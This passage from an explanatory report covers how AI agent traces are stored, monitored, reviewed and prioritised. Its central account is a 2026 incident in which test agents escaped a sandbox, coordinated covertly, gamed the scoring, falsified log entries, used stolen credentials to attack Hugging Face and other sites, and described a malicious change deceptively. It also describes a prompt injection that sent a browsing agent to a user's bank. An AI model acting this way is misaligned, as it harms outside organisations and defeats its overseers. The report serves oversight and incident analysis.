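For plain text, the storage is probably the smaller part of that cost. Suppose that a company keeps ten million traces of 100,000 tokens each, and that a word takes up six bytes:

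- 100,000 tokens × 0.75 = 75,000 words, or 450,000 bytes per trace
- 450,000 bytes × 10 million = 4.5 terabytes

One large hard drive can hold that. If the software saves the full prompt at every step, the total could be about 20 times larger, because re-read text made up 95% of the tokens in Zhu and colleagues' sessions. Screenshots would add much more.

A monitor would process a trillion tokens to read the ten million traces once. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost $1 million, or $20 million if the monitor read the full prompt at every step. This difference may help explain why Anthropic checks all of some agents' output but only a sample of the traffic where the monitor also reads the prompt.

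Companies also have to decide how long to keep records that may contain private information. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Some attacks consist of requests that each look harmless, and Anthropic has caught several such attacks only by examining many requests together. Customers who chose Anthropic because it kept none of their data may object.

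Stored transcripts also let a team look for misuse that a broken monitor may have missed. For almost a year, Anthropic ran about 133 million exchanges between outside contractors and its models without the software that blocks dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the log of flags, so nobody reviewed the conversations that the software would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. A count of flags would have been zero throughout, so a team should also record how many traces its monitor has checked.

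### Records held by several firms

Even a bank willing to pay for storage may not have the whole record. Srikumar and Nguyen note that the data is spread across organisations that don't share it. If an agent rejects a client, the bank may have the agent's instructions and final decision, while the company that supplies the model has the reasoning and a credit agency knows where its figures came from. A reviewer at the bank might see that the agent relied on a wrong debt figure but not know whether the agency made the error or the agent misread the figure.

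Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format that records which model the agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with privacy rules built in. A shared format would make records from different firms easier to combine, but it would not in itself require a firm to share its records, so the bank would also need contracts that give it access.

### Cheaper checks

Running a second model over everything also adds cost. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's real-time classifiers, which check a model's input and output text for forbidden content. The classifiers once added 23% to computing costs, but Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more expensive one only on the small share that looked risky.

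Suppose the light check adds 0.5% to the cost and sends 2% of traffic to the full check, which would add 23% if it ran on everything. The total added cost is 0.5% + 2% × 23%, or about 1%. Using two stages can reduce recall, because the full check never runs on what the light check lets through. If each stage catches 90% of the bad cases that reach it, together they catch 81%. Agent traces may also be harder for a light check to judge than chat messages, since the evidence can be spread over many steps.

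### More alerts than people can review

The main precedent for how monitoring agents might affect reviewers is computer security, where thousands of alerts arrive each day. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, analysts routinely miss critical signals. They also cite a figure that 71% of staff in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, experience burnout. Heavy alert queues may not be the only cause of this burnout, and the figure does not measure missed attacks.

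Reviewing 1,000 alerts at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, so a company that received that many every day would need about 31 people reviewing for eight hours a day. OpenAI and Anthropic send people only about 50 traces a week. This gives their reviewers time to think about each trace, but the companies rely on software to correctly discard almost all the others.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing tasks for training its models faster than it could vet them. Automated checks flagged tasks that were broken or rewarded cheating, and a person had to decide on each flag. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During that month, it flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems.

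Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use for longer. More staff alone would not have solved this problem. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with the people who built the tasks to make the flags more precise. A company that monitors agents could also have a second reviewer check a random sample of dismissed flags. If the second reviewer disagrees with 10 of 100 dismissals, the first reviewers are probably dismissing real cases, which a better monitor alone would not fix.

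The right reviewer may also be hard to find. When a monitor flags the bank's agent for rejecting a client, someone has to decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that this takes knowledge of the field as well as practice in sorting alerts. If the bank takes on 2,000 clients a day and the monitor flags 5% of the cases, reviewing the 100 flags at 15 minutes each would take a specialist 25 hours, or more than three working days for every day of business.

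## Two large incident reviews

After a serious incident, investigators review traces that nobody had time to read when the agents produced them. In 2026, three outside researchers reviewed the traces from the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI searched its older records for other cases where its agents had interfered with outside systems. Both reviews covered far more material than people could read, so AI models did most of the reading.

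### The attack and the investigators

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test named ExploitGym, in which tens of thousands of agents each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, which they used mainly to work out how to cheat the automatic scoring. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the scoring worked. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

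*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the three studied the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

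The reviewers' two main sources of evidence were a copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and a collection of about 1,300 traces that included the agents' reasoning. Most of these traces were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was 5 million, which is only a guess, one person would need about 340,000 hours to read them all, or 170 years of full-time work.

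The messages were shorter but hard to understand. Agents wrote them in a compressed style full of abbreviations and invented names. They also split files into hundreds or thousands of fragments, so the 70,000 items took up 1.2 million entries. To understand a message, the investigators often had to find the trace of the agent that wrote it.

### How they chose the traces

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 traces and then about 200 more. It had found these roughly 285 traces by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address or the weaknesses the agents had exploited. A search like this finds the agents that carried out the break-in but can miss agents that helped in other ways, such as by assigning work. It also makes the attack look like a larger part of the agents' activity than it was.

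During the second visit, the investigators checked how much was missing by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then searched more carefully for the agents that wrote those 15, and also tried a larger sample.

| Check of the 285 traces | Messages about the attack | Author found |
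|---|---|---|
| Investigators' search | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| OpenAI's closer search | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| OpenAI's larger sample | about 300 | 25% |

Fifteen messages are too few for a good estimate, since a result of 6 out of 15 is compatible with a true share from 16% to 68%. The larger sample gives an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points. OpenAI allowed for authors its search had failed to recognise and put the share at roughly 30%, so for about 70% of the messages about the intrusion, the search designed to find it had missed the author.

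This result affected what the investigators could see. They had asked for a broader set of traces on 3 August, and OpenAI had replied that assembling it would take substantially longer. They agreed to continue with the traces they had, as long as the report described the gap. In their next draft, they warned that these traces contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked and confirmed this, and invited them back to study a larger set.

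The larger set contained 1,196 traces, including some the investigators already had. OpenAI found them by searching the text of ExploitGym traces from 7 to 13 July for the message board's location. Outsiders can judge this rule more easily than a list of suspicious signs because they can see exactly what it includes. It would miss agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents had sent through the same software. Wijk and colleagues thought this was plausible but did not check it closely. They also found agents sharing files through outside services.

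They then drew another 100 random messages and had an AI agent look for the authors:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the author and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely author but not the action | 6 |
| Did not find the author | 1 |

(A more detailed breakdown in the same report adds up to 101, so one of the smaller numbers must be off by one.)

Because one of the 100 messages failed the check, up to 4.7% of all messages could still have come from agents outside the collection, at 95% confidence. The investigators estimate that the agents they had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, which is close to the limit of what 100 messages can support. They estimate that they could read only a bit over 90% of the activity, because many traces had gaps or ended early. In over 7% of the traces, agents had falsified some entries, although the cases the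 investigators found were all small tests.

Every message in the sample came from the board, so the check provides no information about agents that took part in the attack without using the board, and little about agents that read it but seldom wrote to it. An AI agent did the tracing, so some of the 93 matches could be wrong.

### What the larger set changed

After the first visit, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. The larger set from the second visit let them follow a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that acted on it, and so work out who had assigned tasks to whom and the order of the main events. They could also sort the messages into broad types, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been.

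It also corrected the investigators' misunderstanding of a word that kept appearing in the messages. They had taken it for a phase of one of the agents' projects, but it was usually the name of an agent. That agent was an important coordinator that sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Someone who read only the 285 traces, however carefully, might never have noticed the mistake.

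Most of the published analysis uses the larger set, but a few findings come from earlier work with far fewer traces. For example, the investigators checked 10 to 30 traces to learn whether the agents understood that the attack was outside their task. The agents often acknowledged this, and none concluded that the attack was an intended part of the task. By the rule of three, finding no such case in 30 random traces would still be consistent with agents reaching that conclusion in up to 10% of all traces.

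The traces gave only rough start and end times, so the investigators also had to reconstruct the order of events. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for instance by asking the computer for the date, and assumed that the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced. To test this, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, the test mostly covered stretches with many known times, and the worst error, about nine hours, was in a stretch with few. The estimates are therefore probably accurate enough to show that one event came a day before another, but perhaps not that one agent copied another within a minute.

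### How AI analysts read the traces

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed further agents of their own. These AI analysts eventually made 12 searches of the full collection. Each search looked for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to alert a human, and worked as follows:

1. The model read every part of every trace and listed the most relevant entries.
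2. It explained each entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
3. Another AI analyst read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and returned to the traces where it needed more context.
4. It wrote a report on how common the behaviour was, with the most notable examples.
5. The investigators read the report and checked some of the passages themselves.

The speed of this work depended on how many tokens a minute OpenAI let the investigators process: 40 million at first, 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. If the traces averaged 5 million tokens, one search of all 1,300 would take at least 2.7 hours at the lowest limit and 16 minutes at the highest. Twelve searches would take more than 32 hours at the lowest limit and a little over three at the highest. On a two-day visit, the limit therefore determines whether the investigators have time to look at a result,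 change the instructions and search again.

OpenAI also had to turn off the filters that stop GPT-5.6 Sol from handling cyberattack material, because they interfered with the analysis. An outside team might not be able to use the model on such traces without the developer's help.

The $400,000 comes to about $300 a trace, including repeated and abandoned analyses. At the $50 an hour used earlier for human reviewers, reading a 5-million-token trace once would cost about $13,000. The AI analysts were much cheaper, but they produced well over a thousand pages that people had to read.

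At 300 words a page, a thousand pages take about 21 hours to read at an ordinary speed, or seven hours for each of the three investigators. But the reports were often hard to follow and did not put the most important findings first. In the last round, the investigators had no time to read much of the models' analysis of the traces from three of the 12 searches, which covered joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks.

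### Where the AI analysts went wrong

Some of the errors were simple. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart for an early draft, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. The search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real. When the investigators asked for anything interesting in the traces, many of the claims they got back did not hold up, although a few led to useful examples.

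GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to adopt an agent's viewpoint was harder to notice. In one trace, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described the change as temporary diagnostics. The AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then gave the case to a second AI analyst using the same model, which replied that the first may have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

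This weakens one of the report's more reassuring findings, that agents very rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by people. The evidence comes largely from searches by a model that tended to interpret the agents' behaviour favourably. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their searches could have missed stronger examples, especially if there were only a few. They also note that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack. They found no case in which it had lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

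They think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors and written more useful reports. They also think an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. These views are compatible because "enough time" could mean more than a century of work.

Nobody has tested the first view on these traces. In the experiments on hidden errors, people missed about half the errors in much shorter material, so a human team would have made mistakes too, though probably different ones. A person is unlikely to invent a difference between two datasets or excuse a break-in because other agents approved of it, but might well lose concentration after two million tokens.

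Counting the traces that went into a chart would reveal missing data within minutes. A lenient description is harder to catch because it reads well and may contain no false statement. Someone has to check it against the original passage, and the investigators mostly read passages that an AI analyst had picked out. They also read some random excerpts, but could cover very little this way in six days.

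### OpenAI's search of its older records

The investigators had agreed with OpenAI not to cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and OpenAI looked into this itself. At the end of July, eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported that agents had used publicly exposed credentials to get into accounts at four other services during the same incident. By 25 September, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations about various incidents, and within days it had notified more than 100.

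OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face attack as mainly a security problem. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, OpenAI later concluded that the models had resorted to unacceptable strategies on hard tasks. Agents get hard tasks in all kinds of work, which is a reason to search far beyond cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's examples include agents that bypassed website access controls while looking for information, and agents that filled public wiki pages with messages to one another.

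Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, reports that the records total 50 petabytes. OpenAI is working back through them month by month, using AI models for much of the sifting, and the review costs more than $500,000 a day. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the company expects the review to take months. At $500,000 a day, ninety days would cost $45 million. OpenAI plans to add more computing power as it refines the process.

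OpenAI calculated that one person would need about 66 million years to read all the data without a break if it were plain English text. The arithmetic is right for words of about six bytes each, but none of these accounts gives the proportions of text, images, program files and repeated copies of the same prompt. The figure therefore reflects the amount of storage, and the amount to read could be far smaller.

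The search covers particular kinds of actions by agents, including accessing and changing websites, and using passwords, access keys or other sensitive credentials. It could miss harm an agent did through permitted actions, such as sending false information from an account it was allowed to use.

The number of notified organisations may include some that no agent broke into, because OpenAI says it prefers to notify when an agent's activity exposes a possible weakness, even if the information may have been public all along. The total also depends on how far the search has got, and most of the newly reported acts could be months old. Its growth from four services to over 100 organisations in about two months is therefore poor evidence that agents were behaving worse.

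### From the act to its discovery

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into one of the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service's web applications and accessed non-public fire statistics. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September. It spent 48 hours reviewing the case and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, on 1 October, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system*. OpenAI believes the agent retrieved no personal information.

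Other incidents had very different delays:

| Incident | Date of the act | OpenAI identified it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| New South Wales parks service | June | 29 September | 91 to 120 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Unauthorised internet access in training | September | Within minutes | 15 minutes to an alert |

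The Guardian attributed the gap between the Medicare and New South Wales disclosures to the volume of data. A search that starts with the most recent months also reaches the oldest acts last, and by then the affected organisation may have deleted the logs it needs for its own investigation.

Volume explains only part of the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI knew about the breach on 11 August but did not alert the government until 10 September, when it sent a five-paragraph notice to a public email address. A faster search would not have shortened those 30 days. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI admitted it should have informed the government more promptly. In the New South Wales case, OpenAI took two days to give notice.

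OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. They decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month earlier, another internal team had seen an agent use the message board and other instances of agents on the internet without permission. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the incident.

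OpenAI was still slow to connect the attack with its own agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

These delays call for different remedies. In New South Wales, nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the act for months, so better monitoring might have helped. In June, a monitor raised an alarm and staff looked into it, so the weak point was the decision that followed. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had found the problem but was slow to report it.

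OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and tested it on a recording of the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the restricted environment they were supposed to stay in, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after studying the incident, so it knew what the system had to catch. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had dismissed an earlier alert two weeks before the breach.

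The September case is better evidence because OpenAI could not have prepared for it in the same way. During training, a model found a way onto the live internet. The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, before the run had ended. This is still only one case, and OpenAI would have had no success to report if the monitor had missed it.

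### How the two reviews compare

| | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Material | About 1,300 traces, over 70,000 messages and files | About 50 petabytes |
| Selection | Search for use of one message board | Searches for certain kinds of act, month by month |
| Test of coverage | 100 random messages | – |
| Cost of AI models | About $400,000 in total | Over $500,000 a day |
| Time from act to review | About two weeks | Up to several months |
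| Role of outsiders | Did the analysis | – |

A dash marks something that OpenAI does not seem to have published. The models for the whole METR and Redwood investigation cost less than one day of OpenAI's review. But that investigation was much easier because the investigators already knew the week, the test and the victim, whereas OpenAI's review has to find incidents that nobody has reported.

The most important difference is that Wijk and colleagues tested their coverage and can state roughly what share of the message board's activity they had. The same method had earlier exposed the weakness of the 285 traces. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's search finds nine in ten unauthorised acts or one in ten. OpenAI could publish an estimate without revealing any names, for example by taking the incidents discovered in other ways and reporting what share its search had also found independently.

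Outside records could supply such incidents. Fortune (2026) describes a public wiki on which researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, many of them tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Anyone can choose such a name, so the names are weak evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. But the activity also stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers did not need OpenAI's permission because the edits were public. They could not have used public records to find an agent that quietly copied a private database.

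The METR and Redwood investigation was independent in a more limited sense. OpenAI set its dates, supplied its data and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the internal model that had led the attack. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They also say they considered that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

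Fortune (2026) argues for a regulator with the power to investigate such incidents and make AI companies hand over evidence. A regulator could choose its own sample and would not depend on an invitation. But it would have just as much text to review, and would need either a large budget for AI models or free use of the models it was investigating.

### Rates and dismissed alerts

Neither review can show how often agents misbehave. Of the 533 agents active on the message board for some hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. But these agents had already found the board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If it launched at least 20,000, at most about 6% reached the board and 3.5% took part in the attack. Even these figures come from an unusual test, with many impossible tasks and a model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

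Case reports also make earlier warnings look clearer than they were. Readers can't fairly judge the response to the 27 June alert, which looks like an obvious missed chance, without knowing how many similar alerts staff had looked into around that time. If it was one of three, they should probably have stopped the evaluation. If it was one of 300 and the rest were harmless, stopping every time might have halted testing, and the company would have needed a better way to rank its alerts.

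## Deciding which agents get close inspection

A team can rank its agents for inspection before any of them has produced a trace. It already knows each agent's task, which model runs it and what it is allowed to change, and can use these facts to estimate where an hour of reading would uncover the most harm. Flags and clusters can later help the team choose which traces to read, but only for agents that its monitor covers.

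### What an agent could damage

An agent's permissions are the best starting point. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, separates factors that make harm worse from factors that make it more likely. An agent that can only read a database cannot corrupt it, while one that controls a whole computer can do nearly anything a person could do on it. IMDA also counts access to sensitive data as a factor, because a read-only agent can still leak what it reads.

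Agents' permissions change, so a ranking based on them goes out of date. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for direct action, such as editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

IMDA's examples of actions that are hard to undo are emailing an outsider and signing a contract, which creates obligations that remain even if someone corrects the database. Such actions were rare in Anthropic's sample, so a company could probably list the agents that can take them.

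Irreversible harm is more serious, but reading the trace afterwards can't repair it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that later review is not enough for irreversible actions if the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is unacceptable. Reading traces is more useful when harm continues until someone finds it, or when the agent is likely to repeat a mistake.

IMDA says access to outside systems affects both how much harm an agent could do and how likely a problem is. The possible harm is greater because the agent can leak data or overload other people's systems with requests, and a problem is more likely because outside text can contain an attacker's instructions. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a web page with hidden text that directed Comet, Perplexity's browsing agent, to the user's banking site to extract login details. This example shows that such attacks are possible,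 but we can't tell from one case how common they are.

### How likely a problem is

Long runs give an agent more chances to go wrong. If every step had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a problem, a run of 100 steps would have about a 1% chance of at least one problem, and a run of 1,000 steps about 9.5%. Real steps are not independent, because one error can cause another. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure and then orders the wrong quantities.

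However, a trace ten times as long also takes about ten times as long to read, so the number of problems found per hour of reading hardly changes. Length is a good reason to move an agent up the list only if a monitor or a timeline lets the reviewer skip most of the trace.

A new model deserves more attention because the company has no record of how it behaves in the company's own work. IMDA suggests that a model update may call for a full review, while a small change to a prompt may need only a light one. The evidence for giving unusually persistent models more attention is weaker. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's highly persistent internal model. This would count strongly against the model only if a much smaller share of all the agents in the test ran on it, and OpenAI does not seem to have published that share.

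The same attack is also the main evidence about impossible tasks, since many of the tasks in that test had no solution. Impossible tasks might matter because an agent given one can succeed only by cheating. But people studied this case because it went badly, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents with impossible tasks misbehave. A team can reduce the risk by having someone check any task that every agent has failed.

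Earlier flags are useful for choosing which agents to inspect if the team accounts for how many of each agent's traces it checked. If reviewers confirmed two bad runs among 2,000 checked traces from one agent and one among 50 from another, the second agent has fewer confirmed cases but a higher rate, 2% against 0.1%. However, a rate based on one case is very uncertain.

A clean record can justify less scrutiny of an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. But a long list of approvals is poor evidence of reliability, because reviewers may keep approving out of fatigue, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out. The record also applies to one combination of model, tools and tasks, so it is weaker evidence once the agent has a new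 model or a new tool.

### A formula for ranking

A simple rule combines these factors:

priority = (chance of a problem × harm × chance that a reviewer finds it) ÷ review hours

The result is the harm a reviewer can expect to uncover per hour of reading. The four agents below and their numbers are invented. One point of harm could stand for an hour of repair work.

| Agent | Chance of a problem per run | Harm | Chance of finding it | Hours per run | Priority |
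|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production coding agent | 0.005 | 100 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Web researcher | 0.02 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Sandboxed test agent with a possibly impossible task | 0.20 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Read-only summariser | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.045 |

The test agent is 40 times as likely to cause a problem as the coding agent. It still ranks lower for inspection because its sandbox should contain the damage and its traces take longer to read.

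Suppose that each week the team has 40 hours for review and the coding agent produces 30 runs. If reviewers read all 30 and spend the other ten hours on the web researcher, they will uncover about 15 points of harm in an average week. If they instead spent ten hours on each of the four agents, they would uncover about 9.

Now suppose that nobody is sure the test agent's sandbox works. If the agent could get out and interfere with other systems, the team might raise its harm from 2 to 20:

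0.20 × 20 × 0.9 ÷ 2 = 1.8

The test agent moves from third place to first, with more than four times the coding agent's score, so the ranking depends on the number the team knows least about.

The team doesn't need an exact value for that number. The test agent ranks above the coding agent when its average harm exceeds about 4.4 points. If the harm is 2 points when the sandbox holds and 20 when it fails, the average passes 4.4 when the chance of failure is above about 14%. An engineer might improve the ranking more by spending an afternoon trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox than by spending it reading traces.

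Other guesses also affect the ranking. If the coding agent's chance of a problem is 0.2% rather than 0.5%, its score falls to 0.16 and it drops from first to third in the original table.

The chance that a reviewer finds a problem is easier to measure, for example with planted cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) also suggests having people study real past cases with plenty of time, then comparing the results with what reviewers find under their usual workload.

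When a monitor has checked the traces, the team can replace the first term with the monitor's precision for that agent. With 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, about 14% of flagged summaries would be bad, compared with 1% of all summaries. A flagged summary would score about 0.63, more than the 0.40 for an unchecked coding run, and a flagged coding run would score about 5.9. The ranking of agents therefore helps order flagged traces as well as unchecked ones.

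### Agents that can communicate

Scoring agents separately can give misleading results if they pass work to one another. Suppose the coding agent reads the summariser's notes before it changes any live software. If one faulty summary in 20 leads the coding agent to cause 100 points of harm, the expected harm from each faulty summary rises from 0.5 to 5.5. The summariser's score then rises from 0.045 to about 0.50, above the coding agent's.

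Sometimes no single agent is responsible for a harm. IMDA describes a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a second agent that blocks large refunds to protect revenue. Each may be following its instructions, so a reviewer who reads only one trace could find nothing wrong, even if customers never receive the refunds they were promised. Reid and colleagues, in a report for Australia's industry department, use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that comes from many individually reasonable actions and can be explained only by examining the agents together.

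Agents can also use each other's permissions. An agent that isn't allowed to delete files can ask one that is, and language models tend to treat such a request as legitimate. A team should therefore score a group of agents by everything its members can do between them.

Random samples of single traces are a poor way to study these exchanges. If a team reads a random 10% of each agent's traces, it will read both sides of only 1% of exchanges between two agents. It would do better to pick 10% of the exchanges and read every trace involved.

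The team can decide which agents belong in a group by looking for shared memory, files, login details or message channels. It should base the grouping on what the agents can access, even if nobody intended them to communicate, as was the case with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Reviewers also need records that let them follow work from one agent to the next. Reid and colleagues recommend:

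- a permanent identifier for every copy of an agent, so that reviewers can tell identical copies apart
- a log of each message and each task that one agent hands to another
- a short readable record with every handover, giving the task, the sender and the receiver
- a diagram of how information moves between the agents

They also warn that sub-agents can keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped. A reviewer who reads only the main agent's trace might think the work has ended.

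Reading a whole group takes longer, so the team will cover fewer cases. If a group is too large to read in full, the reviewer can start with the handovers where an agent with few permissions asks one with more to do something.

### Keeping time for random traces

If reviewers read traces from only the highest-ranked agents, they can't discover that a low-ranked agent is worse than expected. Any problems in its traces go unconfirmed, and its clean record then seems to justify the low rank.

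Part of the review budget should therefore go to random traces from low-ranked agents. If the team in the example spends 4 of its 40 hours on the summariser, it can read 40 summaries a week, or 520 in 13 weeks. If reviewers find no faults, the true fault rate is probably below about 0.6% (by the rule of three), and the guess of 1% was too high. If they find 20 bad summaries, the rate is around 4%, and the summariser's score should be about four times as high.

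Taking those four hours from the web researcher would reduce the harm uncovered by about 1.1 points a week, or 7% of the total. This seems worthwhile, because the four hours are used to check a ranking that decides how the team spends the other 36. The sample is too small to detect a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs, so a low-ranked agent that could do severe harm still needs firm limits on its permissions.

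Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, checks its lowest tier in a similar way. According to IMDA's case study, Dayos uses an agent to handle internal IT requests and has sorted the types of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Type of request | Share | Role of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Password resets, access requests, status questions | 60% | Acts after the user confirms |
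| Changes to accounting categories, failed connections between systems | 30% | Proposes a fix for an engineer to approve |
| Production deployments, security changes | 10% | None |

Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a cross-section of the requests that the agent handled without an engineer. These audits are important because the employee who requests an action also confirms it, and an employee who receives too much access has little reason to object. Dayos considers these actions fully reversible, but the employee may read confidential files before Dayos withdraws the access.

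A ranking can also leave agents out. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which staff create agents without any central record. A random sample from the company's list would miss these agents, so it may be safer to draw the sample from billing records or logs of calls to the model.

### Published guidance

Most official advice uses similar factors. The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the need for monitoring on three:

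- **Stakes.** An agent that handles medical or financial data has high stakes, while one that schedules meetings has low stakes.
- **Reversibility.** Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible.
- **Affordances.** These are the things an agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions.

The Partnership, whose members include companies, universities and civil-society groups, listed these factors for automated checks that can stop an agent while it works. They also suit choosing which traces to read, but the Partnership's public summary doesn't include a way to weigh them against each other.

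IMDA's framework uses similar factors and adds more about likelihood, such as the complexity of the task and the use of agents from outside suppliers. Reid and colleagues would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and send people those that are high-impact, irreversible, new or uncertain. They also recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the company has to slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This limit is useful because ranking alone doesn't stop the number of unread high-priority traces from growing.

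The agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it looks because they draw on each other. Srikumar co-wrote both the Partnership's report and the article with Nguyen, which recommends matching monitoring to risk. IMDA cites the Partnership's report and earlier work by the Gradient Institute, where Reid and colleagues are based.

The EU AI Act will turn some of this advice into law, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's guide to the proposal that delayed these rules, lists record-keeping (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14) among the duties affected. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the final dates:

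| Systems | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products that already fall under the EU laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

An Annex III system placed on the EU market before the requirements start to apply has to meet them only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that repairs a shop's billing program would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop would have to decide for itself how closely to inspect it.

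*AI Agents Under EU Law* warns that the way companies apply Article 14 could make a human overseer a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. It also warns that companies might reduce the scope of oversight if every approval stopped work, and suggests that an agent should continue with any tasks that don't depend on the action awaiting approval.

Google DeepMind's June 2026 roadmap for monitoring its internal agents warns that containing and overseeing them will take increasingly costly measures.

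Nobody seems to have tested whether any of this guidance helps reviewers find more harm per hour than reading at random. IMDA revised its framework after comments from more than 60 companies and included examples from several of them, which suggests that companies can use it. The Dayos case study reports $121,000 a year in lower licensing costs, but it gives no figures for the agent's mistakes or for what the audits found.

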